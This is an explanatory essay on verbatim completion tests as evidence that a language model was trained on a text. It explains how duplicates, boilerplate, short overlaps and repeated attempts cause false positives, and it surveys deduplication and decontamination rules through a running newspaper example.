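# Verbatim completion tests as evidence of training-data use, and how duplicates and short overlaps produce false positives

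## What a completion test is and what it is used to show

A completion test checks whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can continue a known text word for word. The tester gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its output with the actual continuation. If the two match over a long enough stretch, testers commonly conclude that the passage was in the training data, the huge collection of text from which the developer built the model. The name follows *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), which studies the test as a tool for people who can use a model but can't see its training data.

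Authors and publishers use completion tests to argue that a developer trained on their work without permission. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, use the term "training data proof" for evidence meant to convince a third party such as a judge. Privacy auditors want to know whether a stranger could get phone numbers or medical records out of a model, the concern behind the experiments that Carlini (2025) explains to lawyers in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*. Developers also test their own models, and Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a memorization rate and a check for personal information in the memorized output. Makers of benchmarks, the question sets that researchers use to compare models, look for leaked questions because training on them inflates a model's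 score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examines this effect. Researchers who try to make a model "unlearn" a text run the test afterwards to see whether the text is gone. One score, used in *Replay What Matters* (2026), compares the model's continuation of each text's first tokens with the real one.

### The procedure

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright and memorization, gives the example of a model whose training data included fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a". The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating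 these steps until it stops.

Suppose the editor of a local newspaper, the Harbour Gazette, wants to know whether a model's training data included the paper's article about a flood. The editor takes a 100-token passage from the article and splits it in half. The first 50 tokens are the prefix, which the editor will give the model, and the other 50 are the suffix, which the editor holds back. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, estimates that 50 tokens are roughly 37 English words, but the ratio depends on the text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, counted an average of only 25 words per 50 tokens in a collection that includes computer code.

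The cut can fall anywhere, even in mid-sentence. For example, the prefix might end with "and by six the" and the suffix begin with "ground floor of the old customs house stood in brown water". Many other words could follow "by six the", such as "streets", "rain" or "mayor". To pass, the model has to produce "ground", then "floor", and so on for 50 tokens.

A completion test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the model's most probable next token, so the same prefix gives the same output each time. The prefix must not contain the suffix or otherwise give it away. Cooper gives the extreme case of a prompt that asks a chatbot to repeat the first line of a Harry Potter novel and then supplies the line. The chatbot will repeat it whether or not the novel was in its training data.

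The last step is to compare the output with the suffix. In the exact version of the test, every token of the output must equal the corresponding token of the suffix. The near-verbatim version allows a small number of differences, for instance 5 tokens in 50, so the result can depend on how differences are counted. The Hamming distance counts mismatches position by position, while the Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If the model writes "muddy" for "brown", both distances are 1. If it leaves out "old", every later token sits one place too early, and the Hamming distance may count almost all of them as mismatches. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, because inserting "old" and deleting the surplus token at the end restores the suffix. Most testers who want a near-verbatim comparison therefore prefer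 the Levenshtein distance.

One passage is a small sample of a long work, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, test whole books by sliding a 100-token window along the text ten characters at a time. For *The Great Gatsby*, this makes about 27,000 tests. They overlap the windows heavily because an outsider seldom knows how the developer split the book for training.

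The same researchers replace the yes-or-no outcome of greedy decoding with a number, the generation probability. This is the probability that the model, given the prefix, produces the whole suffix when the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

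The probability of a whole completion is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of producing all 50 tokens is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, which is one success in 200 attempts. For 100 tokens it is about 0.0027%. The tester can calculate this without sampling, because a single run of the model over the complete passage gives all the token probabilities. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with public weights, but the owner of a closed model may withhold them. The tester then sets a threshold. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues chose 0.1% in their work on books, which a 50-token suffix reaches if its tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87%.

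### Completion, membership and extraction

A completed passage is one that the model continued correctly. Whether the passage was in the training data is a separate question, and answering it requires a rule for when two texts count as the same. A text is a member if it counts as having been in the training data under that rule, and a non-member otherwise. The strictest rule requires the whole passage to match token for token. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also accept a sequence within a fixed edit distance, reasoning that a model trained on a near-copy has still been trained on the content.

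Many developers and researchers instead use overlap rules based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If each word is one token, "the old customs house" contains three 2-grams: "the old", "old customs" and "customs house". Under the version that Liu and colleagues adopt, a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the training data. Setting n to the full length of the text gives the strict rule. If the only copy of the flood passage in the training data has "muddy" where the Gazette printed "brown", the passage is a non-member under the strict rule, but a member under a rule that allows five edits or one that requires 20 shared tokens in a row.

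A model has memorized a training text if it gives that text a much higher probability than it would have if the developer had trained it without the text. In most cases nobody has built a model without the text to compare against, so researchers look for signs of memorization in the output. The usual sign is extraction, which means getting the model to output a text that it memorized. According to Liu and colleagues, extraction requires both that the model complete the text and that someone verify, for example by searching the training data, that the model was trained on it.

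Earlier work could take the second condition, that the passage was in the training data, for granted. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable "with k tokens of context" if the training data contain it directly after some prefix of k tokens and the model produces it from that prefix under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the first four words with the number, the number is extractable with four words of context. The definition includes membership because the experimenters had the training data and drew their passages from it. The editor of the Gazette doesn't have the training data and must infer membership from the completion. That inference depends on whether anything other than membership could have produced the completion.

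### Three claims that a success may have to carry

Testers draw at least three conclusions from a successful completion, often without separating them. The first is that some copy of the passage was in the training data. The second, which is stronger, is that a particular copy, website or dataset was in the training data. The third is that the model memorized the passage.

Suppose the Gazette had successfully blocked AI developers' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but forty other sites had reprinted the flood article in full and the developer had collected several of those copies. The model completes the passage perfectly. The claim about the text is true, and so is the claim about memorization, because the model learned the wording from the reprints. The claim that the developer took the article from the Gazette's site is false, and an editor could not use the result to determine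 whether the block had failed.

Zhang and colleagues make this problem precise by imagining that the developer has collected a text and then flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove it before training. A test for that text should give different results in the two cases. But if the text is the Gazette's own page and the reprints stay in the collection, the model may well complete the passage in both cases, so a successful completion doesn't show whether the page was removed. They add that other sites quote and write about a text once it is published, so a passage's absence from one place in the training data is weak evidence that it is absent elsewhere.

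The claim about memorization can also fail even when the passage was in the training data. For example, a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 60 is very likely to appear in any large collection of web text, and a capable model will continue it correctly from the halfway point. The model would do so without that page because it learned to count from many others, so the completion is not evidence that it memorized this one.

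A false positive is a test that succeeds although the claim drawn from it is false, so the same completion can be a false positive for a claim about the source and a correct result for a claim about the text. Four things commonly cause false positives. Exact duplicates are word-for-word copies in other places, like the forty reprints, and they mislead anyone trying to identify the source. Near-duplicates differ from the original in a spelling, a name or a missing word, so a search of the training data for the exact wording misses them. Carlini warns that a sequence that occurs once verbatim may have a million near-duplicates. Boilerplate is standard wording, such as licences, page headers and citation templates, which a model can learn from thousands of other documents. Short shared strings are phrases so common that a match is weak evidence about any one text. One example is "United States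 of America", which models probably need no specific prompt to produce, according to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

### Why a failed completion proves little

If the model does not complete the passage, the editor cannot conclude that the article was absent from the training data. Models memorize only part of their training data, so most texts in it would also fail the test. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a failure about whether a text was used in training, and the law paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives lawyers the same caution.

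A model can fail a completion test on a passage it has memorized. Greedy decoding follows a single path, so one wrong token early on can change the rest of the output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an early version of Meta's Llama model is tested on a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy output differs slightly from the book, so the model fails the exact-match test, but under random sampling it produces the book's exact wording about one time in seven.

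The result also depends on the prefix. A longer prefix identifies the passage more precisely, and some memorized text appears only after several hundred tokens of context, which Carlini and colleagues call the discoverability phenomenon. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that other text placed before the prefix can also change the result, more so when the prefix is short. Chatbots are harder to test because the test was made for models that continue the text they receive. Developers train chatbots further to hold a conversation, so a chatbot may comment on the prefix instead of continuing it. The service around the model may also filter its output and block a passage that the model would have completed.

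The ambiguity of a failed completion matters most in attempts at unlearning, where researchers hope for that result. If a model no longer continues a text from its first 50 tokens, it may have lost the text, or it may need a longer prefix or a few more attempts.

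## Why a long match counts as evidence: the probability argument

People who treat a completion as proof of training usually argue that a long passage could have continued in so many ways that a model is very unlikely to produce the exact wording by luck. Liu and colleagues describe this as the intuition behind the test. The argument is sound for text that is hard to predict, but how much a match proves also depends on how often the tester tried and which of the three claims the tester wants to support.

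### The likelihood ratio

A completion is evidence of membership only if it is more likely for a member than for a non-member. Dividing one chance by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, uses that ratio to turn the odds before the test into the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × P(completion | member) / P(completion | non-member)

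Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 1,000 multiplies them by 1,000.

The denominator of the ratio depends on how predictable the suffix is to a model trained without it. Bits of surprise are a convenient measure of this. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, a token with a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and each further halving adds a bit. Probabilities multiply along a passage, so the bits add up.

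Suppose the editor of the Harbour Gazette tests a 25-token suffix from the flood article, and its average surprisal is 2 bits per token under a model trained without the article. The total is 50 bits, so that model would assign the suffix a probability of 2^−50, or about 9 in 10^16. The editor also tests the notice at the foot of the Gazette's pages, which forbids copying without the written permission of the newspaper named in the prefix. Thousands of sites use almost the same sentence, so the average surprisal might be only 0.1 bits per token. The 25 tokens then total 2.5 bits, and a model trained without the Gazette's notice would still complete it with a probability of about 0.18.

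Before the tests, the editor gives each text a 1% probability of having been in the training data. Models memorize little of their training data, so the editor assumes that a model trained on the article would complete it only 1% of the time. For the notice, the editor assumes 50%.

| | Flood article | Page notice |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise of 25 tokens | 50 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Chance of completion, non-member | 9 in 10^16 | 0.18 |
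| Chance of completion, member | 1% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1.1 × 10^13 | about 2.8 |
| Probability of membership before | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of membership after | near certainty | about 3% |

The conclusion about the article hardly depends on the editor's guesses. If the editor had started at one in a million, the odds after the test would still be about 11 million to 1. For the notice, the result depends mostly on the starting guess, and an editor who began at 50% would end at 74%. Even if the model were certain to complete every notice in its training data, the ratio would be only 5.7, because the numerator can't exceed 1.

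### Surprise matters more than length

Boilerplate at 0.1 bits per token needs 500 tokens to reach the 50 bits that 25 tokens of the article supply. More predictable text is even weaker evidence per token. If each token in a list of consecutive numbers carries 0.01 bits of surprise for a model that can count, a 200-token stretch carries 2 bits, and completing it raises the odds that the model was trained on the list by a factor of at most 4. A random nine-digit number carries about 30 bits in a handful of tokens, which is why some publishers and researchers plant random strings in their texts.

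The probability of a match has to be calculated given the prefix, because the prefix can make the rest easy to predict. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines tests that give a model part of a mathematics problem and check whether it supplies the remainder. Wording shared across problems explained only 21% of the 384 completions that the test flagged, although some stock endings are very common. "Express your answer as a common fraction", for example, occurs 6,519 times in the published training data of OLMo 2. Most flags on short remainders had causes specific to the individual problem, such as last words that restated a quantity the prefix had already defined.

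Comparing the model with random typing makes any match look like proof. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely, a given 25-token suffix would have a probability of about 10^−117, even if the suffix were a common page notice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to this comparison because a good model trained without a passage still produces fluent, grammatical text. A match should instead be judged by how likely such a model would be to produce it.

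Two measurements suggest that 2 bits per token is a cautious figure for literary prose. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, scored single sentences from the middle of well-known novels with a small version of OLMo 2, and the median sentence carried about 6 bits per token. Larger models predict better, especially when given a prefix. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues scored four recent books with Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model whose training ended before the books came out. Leaving aside quotations from older works, the most predictable 50-token suffix in each book had a probability between 10^−27 and 10^−21, which is 1.4 to 1.8 bits per token, and the other passages were harder to predict.

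These probabilities assume random sampling, but most completion tests use greedy decoding, which either reproduces the suffix or doesn't. The denominator of the ratio is then the share of comparable unseen passages that the model would complete, which can be much larger than the sampling probability. If the most probable token were correct 60% of the time, independently at each position, the model would complete about 3 in a million unseen 25-token suffixes, far more than 9 in 10^16. Under the editor's other assumptions, a greedy match of that length would raise the probability of membership from 1% to about 97%, and a 50-token match would raise it to near certainty. Tokens in real passages are not independent, since some passages are easy to predict throughout, so a tester can't calculate the share of unseen passages completed by multiplication and needs to run the same test on matched text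 that the model cannot have seen.

### The first extraction study and its false positives

The editor assumed a surprise of 2 bits, but a tester rarely knows the real figure. The only probabilities available come from the model under test, and they may already reflect memorization. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the first such study of a large language model, in which they recovered hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2. They had GPT-2 generate 200,000 samples instead of starting from known texts, and ranked the samples by perplexity, a measure of average surprise per token, on the assumption that memorized text would have the lowest perplexity.

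Much of the text at the top of the ranking was not memorized. Most of these false positives repeated one phrase, such as "I love you", and ranked high because each repetition is easy to predict after the first few. The model also gave a high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100, which are so common that "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" calls their memorization trivial. Other samples were real training text of little interest, such as the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times in the training data.

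"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" looked for text that was much more predictable to GPT-2 than a second measure suggested. One such measure came from a smaller version of GPT-2, which had the same training data but less capacity to memorize it. Another was the text's compressed size under zlib, a program that shortens files by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. A phrase repeated forty times is predictable to GPT-2 but also compresses to almost nothing, so the comparison ranks it lower. In the likelihood ratio, the second measure stands in for a model trained without the text, which nobody has.

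The researchers then inspected 100 candidates from each combination of three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it. Among samples generated without a prompt, ranking by perplexity alone yielded 9 memorized texts in 100 candidates, and ranking by comparison with zlib yielded 59. Overall, 604 of the 1,800 candidates were training text. To confirm this, the researchers searched the web and then asked GPT-2's developers to check the original data. A sample passed that check if all its 3-grams appeared close together in the training data. The researchers acknowledged that this loose rule can produce false positives.

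The choice of comparison also affected which text ranked highly. The zlib ranking kept returning licences and news headlines, probably because a compression program has not been trained on standard wording and so scores it as unexpected. Comparing with two smaller GPT-2 models, which had also learned the common licences, turned up more rare material, with 13 and 10 random-looking strings against one for zlib. A tester who wants to rule out boilerplate therefore needs a comparison model that has learned it.

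### How repeated tries raise the chance of a lucky match

The calculation so far assumes one passage, one prefix and one attempt. If each attempt has a probability p of producing the suffix, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* to estimate how many attempts a user would need to extract a text. They checked it by drawing 1,000 samples from Pythia, an openly published model, for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the predictions. In one example, a single attempt produces the passage 16.2% of the time, so six attempts give a 65% chance of seeing it at least once.

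The same formula gives the chance of a false positive when p is the probability of a match without training. That chance is close to n × p when n × p is small, and it never exceeds n × p, even if the attempts are not independent. With the flood article's 50 bits, a million random samples would raise the chance of a false positive to about 9 in 10 billion, which is still negligible. With a 10-token suffix at the same 2 bits per token, a single attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching, and a million attempts have about a 61% chance of producing at least one match.

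Repeating a prefix under greedy decoding doesn't add a try, but testing another prefix or passage does. If each of the roughly 27,000 tests on *The Great Gatsby* had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a lucky match, the chance of at least one could be as high as 24%. Reporting the hit without the misses is therefore misleading. To judge a single reported match, a reader needs to know how many passages, prefixes and samples the tester tried, and should use the chance of at least one lucky match, rather than p, as the denominator of the ratio.

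A program that searches for prompts tries a huge number of them and learns from each one. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran such a search on Llama 2 13B for a 23-token sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The search found a 22-token prompt that gave the sentence's tokens an average probability above 90%. The prompt included some of the sentence's own words, so it broke the rule that a prompt must not give the answer away. It looked like gibberish, so a reader could easily miss the overlap.

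### Duplicates and the claim about the source

The calculations above apply to the claim about the text but not to the claim about the source. Suppose 200 sites carry the flood article, including the Gazette's own, and the developer certainly collected the other 199. If the model has a 60% probability of completing the article after training on 199 copies, the two-hundredth might raise that to 60.1%. The likelihood ratio for the claim about the source is then 60.1/60, or about 1.002, so an editor who thought it 50% likely that the developer had copied the Gazette's page would still think it about 50% likely after the test. A longer match doesn't help, because the other 199 copies explain 500 matching tokens just as well as 25.

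An experiment with known numbers of copies supports the assumption that one more copy makes almost no difference. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into training data between 0 and 256 times and tested whether the model's loss, its average prediction error on a text, separated the inserted passages from those they had left out. They scored the test by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For passages from little-read books in their largest model, the score was 0.54 after one copy, 0.73 after 16, 0.996 after 64 and 1.0 after 256. A single copy was barely detectable, and beyond 64 copies the score could hardly rise further.

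The same experiment suggests that a completion may be a sign of duplication. In one of the models, the loss on Wikipedia passages differed detectably after 4 copies, but a verbatim completion measure showed a difference only after 16. If other models behave the same way, many of the texts they can complete are heavily duplicated, and for those texts the claim about the source is weakest. Carlini and colleagues did extract strings from GPT-2 that occurred in only one training document, but GPT-2's developers trained it on the whole collection about twelve times, so it processed even those documents repeatedly.

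The ratio for the source is near 1 only if the editor already knows that the developer collected the other copies. If the editor doesn't know whether the developer used web pages at all, a completion makes it more likely that the developer did, and therefore more likely that the developer collected the Gazette's page. This indirect evidence is no stronger than the assumption that a developer who took the reprints would also have taken the original, and that assumption fails if the Gazette blocked the developer's crawler.

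### Whether anyone can calculate the error rate

A judge might reasonably ask how often a test flags a text that the developer did not use. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can answer this for most tests of membership. They mean membership inference attacks, which guess from statistics such as the loss whether a text was in the training data. The false-positive rate of such a test is the probability that it flags a text when the developer trained the model without it. Measuring this rate would require training many models without the text and counting how often the test flags it. An outsider can't do this because they don't know the training data, and retraining even one large model is prohibitively expensive.

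Testers therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each of them. The most common is to run the test on texts published after the model's training ended. Those texts mention newer events and may differ in topic or style, so a model can assign them lower probability for reasons other than their absence from the training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that duplicates also make it hard to choose older texts that were never in the data. Another substitute compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually better written, so a model may assign it higher probability without having been trained on it.

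Nik Khah has since measured how large such effects can be. He replaced one word in sentences from famous novels with a near-synonym and checked that the altered sentence did not occur in OLMo 2's main training collection. The models preferred the original in more than 90% of pairs, by about the same margin whether it occurred once or a hundred times. He concludes that the preference reflects the novelist's better choice of word. In a separate comparison, he kept the same twelve famous lines but replaced the altered versions with newly written modern sentences, which raised the test's AUC from 0.83 to 0.94. Twelve lines are too few to estimate the size of that effect reliably, but its direction is what Zhang and colleagues would predict.

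Zhang and colleagues make an exception for verbatim reconstruction, alongside planted random strings and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text. They reason that a model trained without a long and unpredictable passage would almost never reproduce it, so nobody has to train such a model to find out. They put an approximate bound on the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

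One of their examples is the opening of a *New York Times* article about American intelligence on Russia and the Taliban. The published continuation is only one of a great many plausible ones. The formula treats all plausible outputs as equally likely, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Under that assumption, the flood article's 50 bits correspond to 2^50, or about 10^15, plausible outputs, and a thousand prompts would give a false-positive rate of at most about one in 10^12. The assumption is badly wrong for the page notice, where one continuation is far more likely than the rest, so surprise is a safer measure than a count of alternatives.

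Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't cover duplicated text when the claim is that the model trained on a particular source's copy. Removing the Gazette's page, as in their coin-flip example, leaves the 199 reprints, so the article is no longer one of 10^15 equally likely outputs. In the example above, the model would complete the article 60% of the time without the Gazette's copy, but the formula would put the chance at one in 10^15. They recognise the problem elsewhere in the paper, where they imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could as easily have published a book about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web contains so much writing about him. They use this to reject the comparison with unpublished drafts, but they don't apply it to verbatim reconstruction, where reprints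 cause the same problem more directly.

Their definitions allow the target to be a collection of texts, so the editor can fix this problem by defining it as every copy of the flood article. The collection would have to include near-duplicates as well. A long, surprising match is then again strong evidence against the possibility that the developer trained on none of them. To say anything about the Gazette's own page, the editor would need a passage that appeared nowhere else, such as a paragraph that the reprints had cut.

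## How often unrelated texts share wording: measurements of text collections

The editor of the Harbour Gazette can't make a claim about every copy of the flood article until someone decides which texts count as copies. Developers routinely make that decision when they clean training data. They remove repeated documents (deduplication) and documents that share wording with the benchmark questions they will use to test the model (decontamination). Both steps use overlap rules, and developers' reports of what those rules removed show how much wording separate texts have in common.

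### Rules based on a shared run of text

The simplest overlap rules count two texts as overlapping if they share one n-gram. A developer stores all the n-grams of one text in a lookup table, then moves through the other text one token at a time and checks whether the next n tokens are in the table. A character rule does the same with letters and spaces, so its result does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

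Developers disagree about how long a shared string must be to count as contamination. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for benchmark contamination, and that Meta looked for runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. Fifty characters are about nine English words and 8 tokens about six, so both thresholds are much shorter than the 50-token suffix of a typical completion test. Many later projects use 13 tokens. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training AI agents that use a computer's command line, flags a training task if any 13 consecutive tokens match a benchmark task, on the grounds that requiring longer matches produces fewer spurious ones.

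Other developers treat a short match only as a reason to look further. For medical training data, *MeditronFO* (2026) starts with any shared run of 8 tokens, then aligns the two texts token by token to discard incidental overlaps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, also starts with 8 tokens but removed a document only if its overlap score reached 0.85. Under the rule in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a document must contain at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-grams. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the 50-character string starting at each word of a benchmark question and search for it in a web collection. They call the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur there, "clean" if fewer than 20% do, and "suspicious" in between.

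The number of matches also depends on how the text is prepared. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training collection, converts all text to lower case, drops very common words, and filters out boilerplate and exam instructions before forming 13-grams. A match must therefore consist of 13 words with some content.

### One passage under several rules

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. Their model completed a 50-token passage from a page about the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The passage consists of a short introduction and the opening of the amendment. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed the passage. A search of the original data then turned up near-duplicates, two of which they print.

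An abridged copy, from a page on the right to trial by jury, has an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public" and "where in" for "wherein". A full copy, from a list of amendments, lacks the comma after "prosecutions" and has "state" for "State". If each word and each comma counts as one token, the rules give these results:

| | Abridged copy | Full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run shared with the passage | 13 tokens, about 70 characters | 19 tokens, about 90 characters |
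| 50-token rule | not a match | not a match |
| 20-token rule | not a match | not a match, by one token |
| 10-token rule | match | match |
| 5-token rule | match | match |
| 50-character rule | match | match |

Small changes in how the texts are processed could change the 20-token result for the full copy. A real tokenizer might split one of the words in two, which would bring the run to 20 tokens, and converting both texts to lower case would lengthen it to 29. The rule in *Tmax* would flag both copies, because each shares at least one 13-token run with the passage. The 30% rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* would keep both, because even the full copy contains only about a fifth of the passage's 13-grams.

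The completion was a false positive for the claim about the text if membership requires a 50-token match, because the new model's training data contained no match that long. It was not a false positive under a 10-token rule, which counts the passage as a member.

Edit distance describes these copies better than the longest shared run does. Within the text of the amendment, the full copy is two edits away from the passage and the abridged copy is five, wherever the changes fall. A rule based on shared runs depends on where they fall, since one changed token in the middle of a 50-token passage leaves no shared run longer than 25 tokens. But edit distance takes a lot of computation, because a program has to compare the passage with every stretch of the collection separately. Liu and colleagues describe their search as very computationally demanding and ran it for only six passages.

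A low value of n would catch nearly all altered copies, but it would also catch text that nobody copied. For example, "Every tenant shall enjoy the right to a quiet home" shares six tokens in a row with the Sixth Amendment. From a collection of 33.6 billion tokens, Liu and colleagues deleted every 50-token window that shared an n-gram with any of about 150,000 passages their model had memorized. This removed 0.05% of the collection at n = 50, about 0.6% at n = 20, about 1.6% at n = 10 and 31% at n = 5. Each match removed a whole window, so the matching text itself was a smaller share. Even so, a rule that flags almost a third of a collection because of a small set of passages can't separate copying from ordinary English.

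### How often a match is an accident

Longer runs also produce accidental matches, especially in text with fixed forms. *CIDR* (2026) describes a code collection whose developers removed every file that shared 13 tokens with the solution to a benchmark programming task. This filter removed 907 of 404,720 files, and a single generic way of partitioning a list in PHP accounted for 380 of them. The paper describes most of the removed files as near-matches rather than copied solutions.

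Two texts can also share wording because both quote a third. For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, about 800,000 of 630 million web documents (0.13%). For three of the benchmarks, the overlap was highest in a collection of educational web pages, and it was in the encyclopedic passages that accompany the questions, not in the answers. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a report on 159.6 million documents written by AI models, describes an automatic overlap check that produced 190 matches with SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The developers inspected the matches by hand and found that all 190 were false.

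Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured the accuracy of several rules for detecting copied problems against human judgement. Two reviewers independently labelled 594 pairs, each consisting of a training problem in mathematics and a benchmark problem, without seeing any rule's results. Exact matching, which ignores spacing, capitals and some formatting, made no false matches but found only 7% to 9% of the true copies among the candidates. A looser rule, which also matched pairs that shared at least half of their 13-grams or had similar wording overall, found 26% to 30%. About 70% of the looser rule's matches were correct among training collections and benchmark questions that Xin had set aside for a final check, but only 18% were correct in the rest of the sample.

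A likely reason for the errors is that many competition problems reuse a template with different numbers, so two problems can share most of their wording and have different answers. Comparing meaning instead of wording made the errors worse. At the loosest setting Xin tried, a rule based on similarity of meaning would have removed 59 of 80 sampled training problems, at least 52 of which were different from the benchmark problems. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, adds that calculating similarity of meaning takes too much computation for trillions of tokens.

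### Finding near-duplicate documents with MinHash

Deduplication compares documents with one another, and a collection of a million documents has about 500 billion pairs. MinHash is the standard way to avoid checking them all. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, lists its settings in full:

1. Break each document into overlapping runs of three words, and treat the document as the set of those runs.
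2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. This is the Jaccard similarity, J, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.
3. Put every run through 64 hash functions, formulas that turn text into arbitrary-looking numbers, and for each function keep only the smallest number in the document. These 64 numbers are the document's signature.
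4. Cut the signature into 16 bands of four numbers, and compare two documents only if they agree on at least one whole band.
5. For each pair that passes, calculate J exactly, and call the documents near-duplicates if it is at least 0.8.

The third step works because the smallest number across two documents is equally likely to belong to any of their runs. The two minimums agree exactly when that run occurs in both documents, which has probability J. The chance that a pair reaches the last step is therefore

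1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶

which is above 99.9% for J = 0.8, about 64% for J = 0.5 and about 2.5% for J = 0.2.

The Gazette's phrase "the old customs house stood in brown water" has six runs of three words. If a reprint replaces "brown" with "muddy", two of those runs change. The two versions then share four of their eight distinct runs, so J is 0.5. In a 500-word article, the same change affects 3 of 498 runs, and J is 0.99. MinHash is therefore good at finding lightly edited copies of whole documents.

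MinHash is much worse at finding a copy inside a longer page. If a site reprints the 500-word article above 500 words of readers' comments, J falls to about 0.5 and the page does not count as a near-duplicate, although it contains every word of the article. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of Polish books and newspapers from before 1918, from which MinHash removed only 0.225% by size. The developers then tested 2,944 of the remaining documents for partial overlap and found that 180, about 6%, were at least half contained in the rest. Their settings also let some near-duplicates through, since a pair with J = 0.8 had only a 77% chance of reaching the final comparison.

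### How much text is duplicated

Web collections contain a lot of repeated text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the web text used to train a family of fully open models was cleaned. The text came from 104 crawls by Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web. Filtering for quality left 38.7 billion English documents, and removing exact copies reduced these to 12.7 billion. About 24% of the 38.7 billion repeated another document in the same crawl, and a further 43% repeated one in a different crawl, probably because the crawler had often returned to the same page. Removing near copies with MinHash cut the remaining documents by 24%. In total, about three quarters of the filtered documents were exact or near copies of others.

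Near-duplication varies widely between collections. The rules in the table differ somewhat, so small differences mean little.

| Collection | Source | Documents removed as near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages, after removal of exact copies | Ettinger and colleagues | 24% |
| Armenian web pages | *From Zero to Hero* | 22.4% |
| Somali web pages | *SomaliWeb v1* | 10.6% |
| Russian web pages | *From Zero to Hero* | 0.9% |
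| Polish books and newspapers before 1918 | *Wieszcz-XIX* | 0.14% |
| Text written by AI models | *QVAC Genesis III* | under 0.002% |

*From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports the Armenian and Russian figures, which cover pages collected with the same crawler and cleaned with the same rule. It attributes the Armenian figure to the country's news sites. A second program with nearly the same settings flagged 23.5% of the Armenian documents, close to the original 22.4%. On a smaller sample, the two programs agreed on 99.2% of documents, but only 71.9% of the groups of duplicates matched exactly. The estimated amount of duplication in a collection is thus fairly stable between programs, but the list of copies of any one article is less so.

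Deduplication also affects which copy a model learns from. Ettinger and colleagues kept an arbitrary copy of each set of identical documents and the most recently crawled copy of each set of near-duplicates. A developer using this method could collect the Gazette's own page, discard it and train on a later reprint. If the model then completed the article, the result would be a false positive for the claim that it was trained on the Gazette's page.

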